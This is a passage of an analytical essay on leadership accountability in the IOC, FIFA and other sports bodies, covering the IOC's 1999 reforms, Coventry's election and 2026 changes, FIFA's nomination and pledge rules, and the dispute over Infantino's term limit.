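The pressure for reform came from outside. US West, a sponsor of the 2002 Games, held back $5 million until it had an explanation, and the insurer John Hancock said it would withhold payments until the IOC reformed. In Congress, Henry Waxman introduced a bill to stop American companies, including broadcasters, from funding the IOC until it did. The Independent reported that Congress had also threatened the IOC's tax-exempt status. Samaranch was due to testify in Washington on 15 December 1999 and wanted the reforms passed before then, and the Session met on 11 and 12 December.

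### The fifty reforms

Samaranch chaired the commission that drafted the reforms. Fewer than half of its 82 members came from the IOC, and the outsiders included Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state. Bach led one of the commission's three working groups.

An inquiry for the US Olympic Committee, led by former US senator George Mitchell, had already recommended a more radical change. National committees, federations and similar bodies would elect a substantial majority of the IOC's members, and athletes would choose the athlete members. The IOC's *Rapport de la Commission CIO 2000 à la 110e Session du CIO* (1999) instead kept co-optation, on the ground that it guaranteed the independence of the IOC and its members.

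The Session approved all 50 recommendations. They set today's cap of 115 members and four categories of membership. Most members had been able to stay until they reached the age limit, but would now serve renewable eight-year terms. The age limit fell from 80 to 70, but sitting members kept the old one. Members could no longer visit bidding cities or vote on matters that concerned their own country. The IOC would publish audited accounts of where its money went, and journalists could follow Sessions on closed-circuit television. An Ethics Commission, which the IOC had decided in March to create, began with three IOC members and five outsiders. Only the age limit and the ban on visits met much resistance, and eight members voted against the age limit.

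These changes bore on the president's power very unevenly.

| Reform | Effect on the president's power |
|---|---|
| One eight-year term and at most one more of four years | Ends any presidency after 12 years |
| Executive Board enlarged from 11 to 15 | Slight: more colleagues, whom the Session elects |
| Committee to assess candidates for membership | Could have been large, but the president now helps to shape the shortlist |
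| Renewable eight-year terms for members | Little, as long as the Session re-elects everyone |
| Age limit of 70 | Speeds up turnover, so a president recruits more of the electorate |
| Ethics Commission | Limited: it reports to the president and the board |
| No visits to bidding cities | None directly |

The term limit was by far the most important reform. The drafting commission had offered the Session a choice between a single eight-year term and an eight-year term renewable once, for either four or eight years. A single term would have kept any president from seeking re-election from members recruited during his presidency. The Session chose the four-year renewal, so a president can seek re-election once, after eight years. By then his recruits make up about two-fifths of the voters, assuming 6 per cent turnover. After that vote, they can only help choose his successor.

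The lower age limit tended to have the opposite effect, though probably nobody intended this. If members serve for an average of 14 years instead of 20, annual turnover rises from 5 per cent to about 7 per cent, and after 12 years a president's recruits make up 58 per cent of the membership instead of 46 per cent. These figures are only illustrative, but faster turnover gives more influence to whoever selects the new members.

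The assessment committee might have offset this. The commission proposed a committee of seven people, including outsiders, whom the Session would elect for four years. The Members Election Commission now does this work under the procedure introduced by Olympic Agenda 2020, a reform programme of Bach's presidency. Its chair consults the president before the other members see a shortlist.

Critics in 1999 feared that renewable terms would in effect let members re-elect themselves, and the terms have worked that way. In 2017, the Session used a single vote to re-elect all 16 members whose terms had ended. A member who faces no individual vote has little reason to worry about the result. Mitchell thought the IOC had made significant progress on finance and the choice of host cities, but that its changes to structure and accountability fell short. Mallon was more hopeful and called the package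 a step in the right direction. He had a good case on bribery by bidding cities, but Mitchell's judgment has held up better on the selection of members.

### The election of Kirsty Coventry

Bach left after the full 12 years, although some members had wanted to change the Charter to keep him. Seven candidates stood in the election to succeed him on 20 March 2025. Kirsty Coventry, a former Olympic swimming champion from Zimbabwe, won in the first round with 49 of the 97 valid votes, exactly the majority she needed. Juan Antonio Samaranch, son of the former president of the same name, came second with 28. Sebastian Coe, the head of World Athletics, got eight, David Lappartient and Morinari Watanabe four each, and Prince Feisal of Jordan and Johan Eliasch two each.

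The result surprised many observers, who had expected several rounds of voting. City AM's *After losing IOC election, how about Seb Coe for chair of football* attributes it more to a campaign to elect Coventry than to one to keep Coe out. 3 Wire Sports' *A year into Coventry presidency, IOC launches 'Fit for the Future'* (2026) says more bluntly that Bach "pushed Coventry as his successor".

Coe's supporters also objected to the rules. The ethics body wrote to members in September 2024 that a future president could not go on leading an international federation, according to *Inside story of how Lord Coe was crushed by his old nemesis*, a press article reposted by Arizona Sports Fans. Coe's term at World Athletics ran until 2027, and rumours spread that Bach was sabotaging him. Bach maintained that the process was above board.

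The rule is easy to defend because an IOC president who also ran a federation would have a conflict of interest. It applied equally to Lappartient, Watanabe and Eliasch, who led the cycling, gymnastics and skiing federations. Coe and these three won only 18 votes in total, so the letter alone is unlikely to have cost Coe the presidency.

Bach's influence through appointments is more plausible. Coventry had joined the IOC as an athlete member before he became president, but under him she chaired the commission overseeing preparations for the 2032 Games in Brisbane. The president largely controls such appointments, which give a possible successor experience and visibility. But the ballot was secret, so nobody can tell how many of her 49 votes came from people who had joined under Bach or who followed his advice. She may also have appealed to members as an Olympian and as the first woman and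 first African with a serious chance of winning.

Whatever Bach did for Coventry, he had little influence afterwards. She reversed his policy on eligibility for women's sport and paused his system for choosing host cities. According to 3 Wire Sports, she was widely said to seek very little advice from him. The members who had accepted Bach's policies also accepted their reversal, which suggests that co-optation ties members more to the current president than to the person who recruited them.

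### The changes of 2026

The June 2026 Session was the first big test of how Coventry would use the presidency. An IOC statement reproduced in ICMG's *Fit for the Future* (2026) describes a long consultation with members, federations, national committees and more than 2,200 athletes and their representatives, followed by nine working groups. The members then approved her strategy and a set of Charter amendments.

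They did so without a dissenting vote. The Inquisitor reports that there was also no discussion and no need for voting machines. The members had already talked behind closed doors for about four hours that morning, in what the programme called a workshop. 3 Wire Sports calls this a marked departure from the open Sessions that followed Salt Lake City. The private discussion may well have been franker, but outsiders could not learn which members had objected, or to what.

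The amendments dealt mostly with policy. Reuters reports new wording on keeping sport free of governmental, cultural, societal and economic pressure, which doesn't shift power between the IOC's organs. Under the changes to the sports programme, the IOC will assess individual disciplines instead of whole sports, and it has removed the list of international federations from the Charter. Xinhua's *IOC accepts charter changes on sports neutrality and Olympic programme* (2026) says this was to avoid giving the misleading impression that sports have a permanent place. The changes are sensible if the Games are to shrink, but they weaken the federations' bargaining position with the IOC.

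The choice of host cities is the clearest case of the Executive Board keeping its power. Under Bach, the board put only one candidate, Brisbane, to the Session for the 2032 Games, a process that even members criticised, according to The Inquisitor's *Olympic bids big changes in sight*. The new system adds a stage called Strategic Dialogue, which is meant to let the board shortlist interested parties while involving others more, according to an IOC statement quoted in NDTV's *Olympic Host Selection*. The Inquisitor later judged that members had not been given the larger role they were promised and that power remained with the board. The 2036 host is not due to be chosen until 2029, so members may still get a real choice.

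Since 1999, the IOC has faced a trade-off. A city has less reason to bribe an ordinary member whose vote decides less, but the decision then moves to a smaller group, which the president chairs.

On 16 October 2026 the IOC abolished 12 of its commissions, which it had paused in February. They included those on the Olympic programme, gender equality, sustainability and commercial partnerships, and the advisory committee on human rights. IANS's *IOC replaces commissions with working groups under 'Fit for the Future' reforms* (2026) reports the IOC's reasoning that working groups with clear mandates are more flexible. The IOC kept its Ethics, Audit, Finance, Athletes' and Members Election Commissions.

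On paper this changes little, because the president already appointed the commissions' members, could dissolve the commissions and had to agree to their meetings. It also removes some patronage, since commission posts could be valuable to members, whereas FIFA enlarged its committee system in 2024. In February 2026, for example, the Session let Karl Stoss of Austria stay until 2030, past the age limit. ANOC reports that it did so because he chaired the Olympic Programme Commission and one of the commissions that assess future hosts. The Olympic Programme Commission no longer existed eight months later.

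But a standing commission can return to a subject the leadership would prefer to leave alone, while a working group normally deals with the question it was given and then disbands. The president now has more control over which subjects get sustained attention, and human rights is an obvious subject to monitor. The 2026 changes widened consultation but left decisions with the president and the board, and in some areas gave them more power.

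### The case for co-optation

Defenders of co-optation argue that members who represent nobody can resist governments. According to Farge, the younger Samaranch, now a vice-president, said in June that preserving the IOC's independence was getting harder every day and that the Charter had to provide the means to do it. In 1980, for example, the American government pressed its national Olympic committee to boycott the Moscow Games, and the committee complied, but the IOC held the Games anyway. If national committees had chosen the IOC's members, several governments would have had a way to stop them.

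Yet co-optation doesn't keep governments out, because the IOC can choose heads of state as members, and the rule against taking instructions from a government means little for them. Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, the Emir of Qatar, was among the members re-elected in February 2026 (FrancsJeux, 2026).

Some also argue that individuals are harder to buy in blocs than delegates. No confederation can promise an IOC member's vote, so a bidding city has to approach members one by one, and each approach adds to the risk that somebody talks. But during the scandal Marc Hodler, a Swiss member, described agents who offered to deliver votes for a price, and the former head of Sydney's bid said that one had offered him African votes. It is unclear whether these agents could have delivered them.

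Individuals cost less to win over than associations. Salt Lake City's 13 beneficiaries received an average of about $30,000 each, whereas FIFA's current plan offers each association $25 million. An association has to divide its money among pitches, staff and competitions, and its clubs may ask how it was spent. A scholarship for a member's daughter benefits only the family, and no one in the member's country has the right to see the accounts.

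Co-optation therefore protects the IOC from some outsiders but does little to protect it from its own leadership. Mitchell's alternative would have weakened the president's control over recruitment. But national committees would have gained votes on who became a member while still receiving IOC money, which would have given the president a reason to court them with grants, as FIFA's presidents court the associations.

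## Nominations, vetting and ballots that discourage challengers

Members can vote out an executive head only if somebody stands against him. In three of FIFA's five presidential elections between 2011 and 2023 (2011, 2019 and 2023), the incumbent was the only candidate. Money and appointments partly explain the lack of challengers. Election rules also matter, because they determine how much challengers and their supporters must risk before anyone votes.

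### Date and venue

FIFA's Council chooses the month and city of each presidential election. The month determines the deadline for challengers, because nominations close four months before the Congress. For the election in Rabat on 18 March 2027, they closed on 18 November 2026, 110 days after Infantino withdrew the FIFA Forward Enterprise plan. If the Council had chosen early June, as it did in 2019, opponents would have had until February to find a candidate. The Council set the date before the plan became public, so its choice can't have been a response to the revolt.

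The FIFA Statutes (FIFA, 2024) require only four months' notice of an ordinary Congress, and nominations close four months before it. The Statutes alone would therefore let the Council announce the date on the day nominations closed. In practice, the Council has given more notice, and it called the 2027 election more than six months before the nomination deadline.

Associations must attend an in-person Congress to vote, and can't vote by proxy or by letter. The host government's control of visas could therefore affect who votes, though there is no sign of this in Rabat. Douglas (2026) reports in *FIFA chief Infantino receives support from six Arab federations* that the head of the Moroccan federation was one of six Arab football leaders who publicly backed Infantino in August.

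### Nominations and slates

A candidate for FIFA president needs declarations of support from at least five member associations, which is 2.4 per cent of the total. This is not very demanding, and neither is the requirement to have played an active role in football for two of the previous five years, though it does keep out complete outsiders.

The procedure is less favourable to challengers. Under the Governance Regulations of FIFA (2022), which the Council has since amended, declarations of support for candidates go to the general secretariat, which the president helps to supervise, so the incumbent's administration knows who nominated his opponents even though the vote is secret.

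Each association may support only one person, and if it signs for two, both declarations become invalid. David Nakhid, a former Trinidad and Tobago player, lost his place in the 2016 election because one of his five required declarations came from an association that had also signed for someone else. This may have been a mistake, but an association could do it deliberately to sabotage a candidate.

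Some bodies also require a candidate to present a slate, meaning a complete leadership team. At the Fédération Internationale de l'Automobile (FIA), which governs Formula One and other motor sport, the slate includes seven vice-presidents for sport. The candidate must choose them from a list of people nominated for the World Motor Sport Council, with every region represented, and nobody can be on two slates. For the December 2025 election, the only South American on the list was Fabiana Ecclestone, who supported the incumbent, Mohammed Ben Sulayem, so no other candidate could complete a slate.

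Under such a rule, the number of slates cannot exceed the number of eligible people in the region that has the fewest. An incumbent can therefore prevent a contest by winning over one region's nominees, even if most voters would prefer someone else.

Tim Mayer, an American former race steward, gave up his campaign in October 2025. Laura Villars, a Swiss racing driver who had also hoped to stand, sued the FIA in Paris. On 3 December a judge declined to suspend the election and left the dispute to a full trial, with a first hearing set for 16 February 2026. Ben Sulayem won his second term on 12 December, before any court had judged the slate rule. The FIA said the rule was not new and served regional representation. Regional representation is a reasonable aim, but the FIA could also achieve it by electing the regional vice-presidents separately.

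### Vetting and disqualification

FIFA's Review Committee checks candidates for convictions, sporting sanctions, conflicts of interest and pending investigations. In principle, a candidate fails if the committee finds misconduct directly connected with the post. Beyond that, the 2022 regulations give the committee a "wide margin of appreciation" and require it to keep what it learns confidential. Confidentiality protects candidates from smears but prevents outsiders from judging whether the committee treated everyone alike. Before the 2016 election, FIFA rejected Musa Bility, the head of Liberia's association, after an integrity check and did not publish its reasons.

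A disciplinary case can also remove a candidate. In 2011 Mohamed bin Hammam, the Qatari president of the Asian confederation, stood against Blatter. Caribbean officials then reported offers of $40,000 in cash at a meeting organised for his campaign. He withdrew on 29 May, hours before FIFA's ethics committee provisionally suspended him. Nominations had already closed, and on 1 June the Congress voted 172 to 17 against an English proposal to postpone the election. Blatter, now the only candidate, won 186 of 203 votes.

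CAS annulled bin Hammam's life ban in 2012 for insufficient evidence, although it did not declare him innocent. FIFA later banned him for life again over other matters. The accusations were serious, and the ethics committee could hardly have ignored them just because an election was near. But the rules gave members no chance to nominate another candidate.

The International Boxing Association (IBA) excluded a challenger with less justification. Boris van der Vorst, president of the Dutch federation, wanted to stand against Umar Kremlev in Istanbul in May 2022. Shortly before the vote, a nomination panel ruled him ineligible for allegedly breaking campaign rules, and Kremlev won by acclamation. CAS ruled in June that van der Vorst should have been eligible.

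The IBA then called another Congress, in Yerevan in September, where delegates voted 106 to 36 against holding a new election. Kremlev may well have had the support to beat van der Vorst, but the vote doesn't prove it. Some delegates might have opposed a rerun merely to avoid months of disruption, and Kremlev had by then spent four more months in office. Although van der Vorst had won his case, he never got to run against Kremlev. The IOC later withdrew its recognition of the IBA.

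There could also be little time for appeals before FIFA's 2027 election. The electoral committee is examining the candidacies of Infantino, Philippe Diallo and Kohzo Tashima, each of whom needed at least five declarations. According to Gallagher, an excluded candidate can appeal to CAS. If the committee waited until its deadline of 18 February, CAS would have only 28 days to decide an appeal before the election.

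### Campaigning from office

FIFA allows candidates to keep their football posts while they campaign, which helps any official who stands, but the president most. In February 2026 Infantino wrote to the heads of all 211 associations to thank them for ten years of support (FIFA, 2026). At the end of April he used his address to the Vancouver Congress to declare his candidacy (FIFA, 2026).

Candidates may not campaign before the electoral period, which starts with the opening of the preceding Congress. The February letter came two months before that. A president's letter of thanks passes as ordinary business, but a similar letter from a challenger might look like illegal campaigning. The ban also does not stop others from endorsing a candidate early. Inside World Football's *Conmebol fall into line early with block support of Infantino* reports that the South American confederation backed Infantino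 in April, before he announced his candidacy.

The incumbent's greatest advantage may be help from FIFA's staff, who are supposed to be neutral. Nicholson's *Another rigged election?* describes a template letter that associations in Europe and South America received in April 2022. The letter left the candidate's name blank, and FIFA officials telephoned associations to tell them to write in Infantino's. Signatories also had to promise not to support anyone else. The associations told Nicholson they were afraid to complain to FIFA's ethics body.

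Nicholson had seen the letter, but his account of the calls relies on unnamed associations. Federalna's *Infantino ima podršku više od 200 saveza za novi mandat* (2026), a Bosnian summary of Guardian reporting, describes a similar complaint four years later from some associations, which said FIFA constantly pressured them to confirm their support quickly.

### Why pledges matter before a secret ballot

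By July 2026 more than 200 of FIFA's 211 associations had sent Infantino letters of support, according to *More than 200 countries endorse Infantino for fourth Fifa term*, a Guardian report in the Irish Examiner. The Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Bericht* cites similar figures from the German news agency dpa. Germany was the best-known association that had not signed.

The letters were not binding. Associations could withdraw them or transfer them to another candidate until 18 November, and the ballot would be secret. A Pulse Nigeria guide to an earlier FIFA election notes that associations do not have to vote for the candidate they nominated.

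A challenger needs nominations before anyone can vote for him. If 201 associations had signed and kept their word, the remaining ten could have nominated two challengers at most. Any other challenger would have needed signatories to switch their support in a written declaration to FIFA's secretariat.

Pledges also influence what members expect of one another. Suppose a federation prefers a challenger and values his victory at $5 million. It expects whoever wins to reward public supporters with favours worth $1 million, such as committee seats or tournament matches. It also thinks its endorsement would raise the challenger's chance of winning by half a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 to it.

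Let p be the probability that the incumbent wins without that endorsement. Ignoring the tiny effect of the endorsement on the chance of receiving favours, the expected benefits are:

- endorsing the incumbent: p × $1 million
- endorsing the challenger: (1 − p) × $1 million + $25,000

The federation does better to endorse the incumbent whenever p, his chance of winning, is above 51.25 per cent. At 90 per cent, endorsing him is worth $900,000 and endorsing the challenger only $125,000, so the federation endorses the incumbent even though it would prefer him to lose.

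All 211 federations could have these preferences and still endorse the incumbent, because each expects the others to do so. If they all expected the challenger to win, they would endorse him instead. Publicity helps keep them expecting the incumbent to win. Douglas reports that Infantino's Instagram account had posted letters of support from several federations.

The favours no longer matter in a secret ballot, because nobody can see how the federation votes. It can choose the challenger regardless of any pledge it has signed. Pledges are therefore a poor guide to how federations will vote, but they can prevent a vote from taking place if potential challengers see 200 letters and decide not to stand. The economist Timur Kuran calls this kind of public pretence of support "preference falsification".

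The events of 2026 fit this account fairly well. After the investment plan collapsed, the English, Welsh and Irish associations withdrew their support, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). But no leader emerged. By September, opponents believed that Infantino had enough votes and turned to limiting his powers, according to Reuters sources quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Infantino can rely on enough votes to survive, opponents rethink strategy* (2026). In mid-October, The Express Tribune's *Infantino could pull off 'Houdini' act as critics struggle for candidate* (2026) reported that they were still looking for a candidate.

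The Asian confederation's president, Sheikh Salman bin Ibrahim Al Khalifa, endorsed Infantino later that month (Gallagher, 2026, *Asian backing boosts Infantino as UEFA questions remain*). In August the confederation had accused Infantino of a fundamental breach of trust. Infantino backed Salman's campaign for another term in Asia. Japan's association replied that Asia was not necessarily united, and its honorary president, Tashima, entered the race in November.

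Many associations may also sincerely support Infantino, and the letters don't help to tell them apart from reluctant signatories.

If Prince Ali's accusation about Jordan's endorsement is true, pledges were also a condition of help. Euronews' *Former FIFA Vice President Prince Ali accuses Infantino of 'blackmail'* (2026) reports that he says the approach came during the World Cup. Jamaica Observer's *Jordanian FA chief accuses Infantino’s FIFA of ‘blackmail’* (2026) reports that he also accused FIFA of withholding prize money. Two days later he confirmed that Jordan's players and staff had received what they were owed for the 2025 Arab Cup. The timing proves nothing, since the payment may already have been on its way.

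The closest thing to a reply was a general FIFA statement on 8 August that criticised opponents for using "allegation, insinuation or misinformation". In October, Prince Ali complained that nobody had been allowed to speak or debate at the Asian congress that endorsed Infantino. FIFA and the confederation had not responded when Gallagher (2026) reported his complaint in *Prince Ali challenges Infantino's claim of Asian unity*.

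### Acclamation and the count

Sometimes challengers withdraw after entering the race. Patrice Motsepe became president of the African confederation in 2021 after his rivals dropped out, and two of them then became vice-presidents. Critics quoted by New Lines say Infantino had arranged the outcome. A negotiated withdrawal may spare an organisation a bitter campaign, but it leaves voters without a choice of candidates.

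FIFA's rules once required a secret ballot even for a sole candidate, so the 2011 vote showed that 17 of the 203 votes did not go to Blatter. The current Statutes allow acclamation, and Infantino won by acclamation in Paris in 2019 and Kigali in 2023. The German, Norwegian and Swedish associations had said before the 2023 election that they did not support him, but it is unknown how many others would have withheld their support in a secret ballot.

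In October 2026 Infantino told the BBC that he "was elected by 211 member associations". FIFA has counted votes for him as president only once, in February 2016, after Blatter's resignation. Michel Platini, the UEFA president and early favourite, was serving a ban, and UEFA turned to Infantino, its general secretary.

| Candidate, 2016 | First ballot | Second ballot |
|---|---|---|
| Gianni Infantino | 88 | 115 |
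| Sheikh Salman bin Ibrahim Al Khalifa | 85 | 88 |
| Prince Ali bin Hussein | 27 | 4 |
| Jérôme Champagne | 7 | 0 |

A fifth candidate, Tokyo Sexwale of South Africa, withdrew before the voting. No one came near the two-thirds majority needed on the first ballot. Prince Ali and Champagne lost 30 votes between them on the second, while Infantino gained 27 and Salman three. The contest had no incumbent, and voters could back their favourite on the first ballot and still help choose between the two leading candidates on the second.

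The 2027 election will use a similar system if the electoral committee admits all three candidates. To win on the first ballot, a candidate would need the votes of two-thirds of the associations present, or 141 if all 211 attended. Abstaining would therefore have the same effect as voting for someone else. From the second ballot onwards, the last-placed candidate drops out until two remain. Diallo and Tashima can therefore both stand without splitting the opposition's vote and letting Infantino win early.

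If either challenger withdrew or failed the eligibility check, Infantino could win in the first round with a simple majority of valid votes. He would need 106 if everyone cast a valid vote, 35 fewer than with three candidates.

Prince Ali wants to abolish the secret ballot in FIFA presidential elections. He argues that football officials should answer to the fans and players at home, and that openness would protect associations from coercion behind closed doors, according to Ammon News' *Prince Ali calls to remove secret ballot in FIFA presidential elections* (2026). The accountability argument is a good one, because delegates now vote on behalf of people who can't check what they did. But an open ballot would also let the president check whether associations had kept their promises. The federation in the example above would then have the same reason to vote for the incumbent as it had to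 pledge its support. At a body whose president can distribute favours, secrecy is probably worth the loss of accountability.

### Rules that would help challengers

Each of these devices has a possible remedy, but most remedies create some problem of their own.

| Device | Counter-rule | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of date and venue | Fix the month in the statutes and allow remote voting | Less flexibility, and remote votes are harder to keep secret |
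| Nominations visible to the incumbent | Have an outside notary confirm that a candidate has enough | Members cannot see who is behind a candidate |
| Required slate | Elect the president and deputies separately | The president may have to work with opponents |
| Discretionary vetting | List the grounds for exclusion, publish reasons and decide early enough for an appeal | Some unsuitable candidates get through, and private information may come out |
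| Suspension of a challenger after nominations close | Reopen nominations and postpone the vote | A candidate could withdraw to cause delay |
| Wrongful exclusion | Rerun the election automatically after a successful appeal | Expense and months of disputed authority |
| Campaigning from office | Give candidates equal travel money and speaking time, and let an outside body punish staff who take sides | Members subsidise candidates with no chance |
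| Mass pledges | Cap the number of declarations a candidate may collect | Limits members' freedom to speak, and promises may continue in private |
| Acclamation | Hold a secret ballot in which members can reject a sole candidate | The organisation may be left without a president |

FIFA could easily cap the number of declarations of support a candidate may collect. If a candidate needed five and could collect no more than ten, an incumbent could not collect declarations from almost the whole membership before a rival appeared. Confederations could still announce their support, as South America's did, so the cap would weaken the pressure without removing it.

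Postponements and reruns need more care because the incumbent normally stays in office in the meantime. A delay meant to help challengers could therefore reward an incumbent who caused the problem. Appointing an interim head who could not stand in the election would remove that incentive, but the organisation would have a leader with little authority for some months.

The right to reject a sole candidate would help even when nobody dared to stand against the incumbent. Associations pressured into signing a pledge of support could vote against him without first finding a challenger or being identified as nominators. If he lost, nominations would reopen, and potential challengers would know that a majority wanted somebody else.

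## Term limits and the ways around them

A term limit ends a leader's time in office without anyone having to beat him. Grants, appointments and public pledges help an incumbent win elections, but they are no use if he can't stand. Leaders who want to stay therefore have to get around the limit, and many have.

### The arguments over term limits

*The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual reasons for limiting national presidents' terms. A president who stays long enough can appoint his own people to the courts and agencies meant to check him. He also becomes so well known that challengers start at a disadvantage. Limits can even make authoritarian regimes more stable, because ambitious politicians have less reason to plot a coup if they expect the top job to become vacant.

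*On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Melton and Elkins, 2011) describes a term limit as a precommitment, in which voters restrict in advance their ability to keep a popular leader. Members of an international body have a particular reason to commit themselves early, while they don't know who will be handing out grants in 12 years' time. By the time the limit approaches, they know who that is and may risk losing grants if they oppose him.

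One objection to term limits is that they waste experience. A FIFA president deals with broadcasters, sponsors and host governments over contracts that run for years, and a limit removes him on a fixed date however well he does the job. The loss of experience matters less in an organisation with a competent permanent staff.

Term limits also give a leader less reason to please the voters in his last term. At FIFA that could be an improvement, because pleasing them has largely meant raising their grants. But a leader who can't be re-elected may start arranging his next job, as Dunbar suspected Infantino of doing with the plan to sell a stake in FIFA's tournaments.

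The most serious objection to term limits is that they stop voters from keeping a leader they want. This objection is weaker where elections reveal little about what voters want. When a FIFA president has twice won by acclamation, for example, there is no vote count to show how many members wanted him to stay in those elections.

Some members of the committee that drafted FIFA's 2016 reforms would have preferred an age limit to a term limit. George reports in *FIFA reform committee concludes work amid secrecy* that Sheikh Ahmad Al-Fahad Al-Sabah thought an age limit would have the same effect and allow three or four terms at most, "unless you are young". Infantino was 45 when he became president a few months later, so an age limit of 70 would have let him stay for more than 24 years.

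### Five ways around a limit

Versteeg and colleagues studied every country that had a presidential term limit at any point after 2000, except for a few very small or unusual cases. They identified 234 occasions in 106 countries when an incumbent's time was due to run out, and recorded how the incumbent responded. They counted a leader twice if he evaded one limit and then reached another. They found 60 attempts to stay, or about one for every four occasions. Among leaders who reached the end of their last permitted term, they put the share who tried to stay at about a third.

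| Main strategy | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the limit | 40 | 25 |
| Have the courts reinterpret it | 6 | 5 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Install a placeholder | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| All | 60 | 40 |

None of these leaders ignored the constitution. A term limit is unusually easy to check, so an open violation invites protest, while an amendment makes it legal to stay in office. In Rwanda, 3.6 million people signed petitions asking parliament to let Paul Kagame run again. Kagame announced his candidacy only after voters had approved the amendment.

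Amendments are also conspicuous, which gives opponents time to organise. Popular resistance defeated most of those that failed, and protesters in Burkina Faso and Paraguay set fire to the legislature. A court case attracts less attention. Defense One (2020) reports that Daniel Ortega persuaded a Nicaraguan court that term limits violated his human rights, and courts in Bolivia and Honduras reached similar conclusions.

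A new constitution lets a president argue that time served under the old one no longer counts, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru. Handing the office to a placeholder is riskier because the placeholder may want to keep it. Vladimir Putin's arrangement with Dmitry Medvedev is the best-known success, but four of the six leaders who tried this strategy failed.

The success rates for the rarer strategies are based on very few cases, and leaders presumably choose the methods they expect to work. A president goes to court, for example, when he already controls the judges. The rates therefore don't show that reinterpretation would be safer than amendment for every leader.

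Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only national court to stop an attempt to evade term limits, when it prevented Álvaro Uribe from seeking a third term. Courts helped in 30 per cent of the successful attempts. Mass protests were much more effective than courts at stopping attempts, but international bodies have no public of their own. Football supporters can protest, but they don't vote for FIFA's president and can't easily threaten the delegates who do.

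### FIFA's three terms

An extraordinary Congress in Zurich approved FIFA's term limit on 26 February 2016 as part of a package of reforms, and elected Infantino the same day. Fortune's *FIFA passes massive reform package* (2016) reports that the reforms passed by 179 votes to 22. Article 33(2) of the current Statutes bars anyone from being president for "more than three terms of office", even if the terms are not consecutive.

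The Reform Committee, on which Infantino represented UEFA, had proposed three terms of four years "for a maximum of 12 years". Euronews (2015) and Fortune reported the rule as a 12-year maximum. Article 33(2) includes the three-term limit but omits the 12-year maximum, and the present dispute depends on that omission.

On 16 December 2022, two days before the World Cup final, the FIFA Council met in Doha and unanimously agreed with the Governance, Audit and Compliance Committee that the period from 2016 to 2019 "does not count as a term of office". By that count, Infantino was about to finish his first term, although he had led FIFA for almost seven years. FIFA's *Budget for the 2023-2026 cycle to see USD 9.7 billion invested* reports the decision in a single sentence at the end, headed "Term limit clarification", after covering revenue, tournaments and player agents at length.

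FIFA gave no reasons. FIFA's *Agenda Council meeting no 21* lists only a report on the committee's meeting of 1 December and on decisions the committee had taken by correspondence, and does not mention term limits. In *Foreword of the Chairperson of the GACC*, the committee's chair, Mudgal, wrote that its Review Committee had worked "transparently and with impartiality" that year. FairSquare looked for the committee's report on the matter but could not find it.

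The decision mattered only for 2027, when Infantino would otherwise have had to leave. It made no difference to the 2023 election, because he was already the only candidate and could have served until 2027 on any reading of the rule.

| Period | Days | Years | Number of the term if all count | FIFA's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February 2016 – 5 June 2019 | 1,195 | 3.3 | 1 | none |
| 5 June 2019 – 16 March 2023 | 1,380 | 3.8 | 2 | 1 |
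| 16 March 2023 – 18 March 2027 | 1,463 | 4.0 | 3 | 2 |
| March 2027 – March 2031, if he wins | about 1,461 | 4.0 | 4 | 3 |
| Total | about 5,499 | 15.1 | | |

### The case against a fourth term

In a letter to the Review Committee (FairSquare, 2026), FairSquare and Miguel Maduro, a law professor who chaired FIFA's governance committee until 2017, challenged FIFA's reading on grounds of text, purpose and procedure.

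The textual argument is that Article 33(2) makes no exception for short terms or for terms that begin at an extraordinary Congress. Infantino has won three elections and served after each. The article excludes only terms served as a vice-president or Council member, so its drafters considered which service should not count and did not exclude partial terms as president.

As evidence of the limit's purpose, the letter cites the Reform Committee's 12-year maximum and the scandal that led to it. Infantino's 15 years would be only two fewer than Blatter's 17. It is hard to believe that members who had just lived through Blatter's departure meant to allow a presidency almost as long, or would have approved a limit that failed the first time it was tested.

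The procedural argument is that the Council has no power to decide the question, because the Statutes give eligibility checks to the Review Committee and amendments to the Congress. Maduro, in *Fifa’s Presidential Fourth-Term Test*, argues that a review committee can't credibly police the leadership if the leadership can pre-empt its work. FIFA could answer that the Council merely agreed with a view formed by the committee to which the Review Committee belongs, but then the Council's agreement was unnecessary and the Review Committee remains free to decide the question itself.

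### The best case for FIFA's reading

FIFA's defenders can argue that Infantino spent his first three years completing Sepp Blatter's term. Gallagher (2026), in *FairSquare presses federations to challenge Infantino eligibility*, gives this as the reason for the Council's decision, and theScore's *FIFA president Infantino to stand unopposed for 3rd term* explained the rule the same way a month before the Council met. Blatter won a four-year term in May 2015 and resigned within days. Infantino took over in February 2016 and faced re-election in 2019, when Blatter's term would have ended. A new term starting in 2016 should have lasted until 2020.

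The wording gives this view some support. Article 33(2) provides for election to a four-year period "in the year following a FIFA World Cup", but the 2016 election took place two years after a World Cup and filled a period of little more than three years. On this view, "term of office" means the regular four-year mandate the article has just described, so the 2016–2019 period was not a term of office.

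Many constitutions also make allowances for leaders who take over partway through a term. Under the Twenty-second Amendment, a US vice-president who serves two years or less of a president's term can still be elected president twice. Without such an allowance, a capable person might refuse to take over for a few months because it would count as a full term.

However, the World Cup calendar explains the date of the 2019 election on either reading. FIFA's Statutes also use different wording for replacements who only complete someone else's term. A new Council member serves "for the remaining period of office", and replacements on the independent committees serve for the remainder of the initial term. If a president can't continue, the Statutes provide only that the next Congress elects "a new President, if necessary".

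Even the American allowance would not have helped Infantino, who served about 81 per cent of the period between Blatter's election in 2015 and the 2019 election, well over half. FIFA's reading is arguable, but FairSquare's fits the rule's text better and its purpose much better, and the Congress could have voted for an exception if it had wanted one.

### How a leader could restart the count

FairSquare and Maduro warn that the decision could allow a president to stay almost indefinitely. If a term counts only when it lasts four full years, the president can ask the Council to hold the next election slightly early. The Council already sets the electoral calendar, as it did for 2023. Article 33(2) requires an election in the year after a World Cup, but that would hardly restrain him. Starting from 18 March, he could have each election held one day earlier in the year than the last, and would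 reach 1 January only after 76 elections, or about three centuries.

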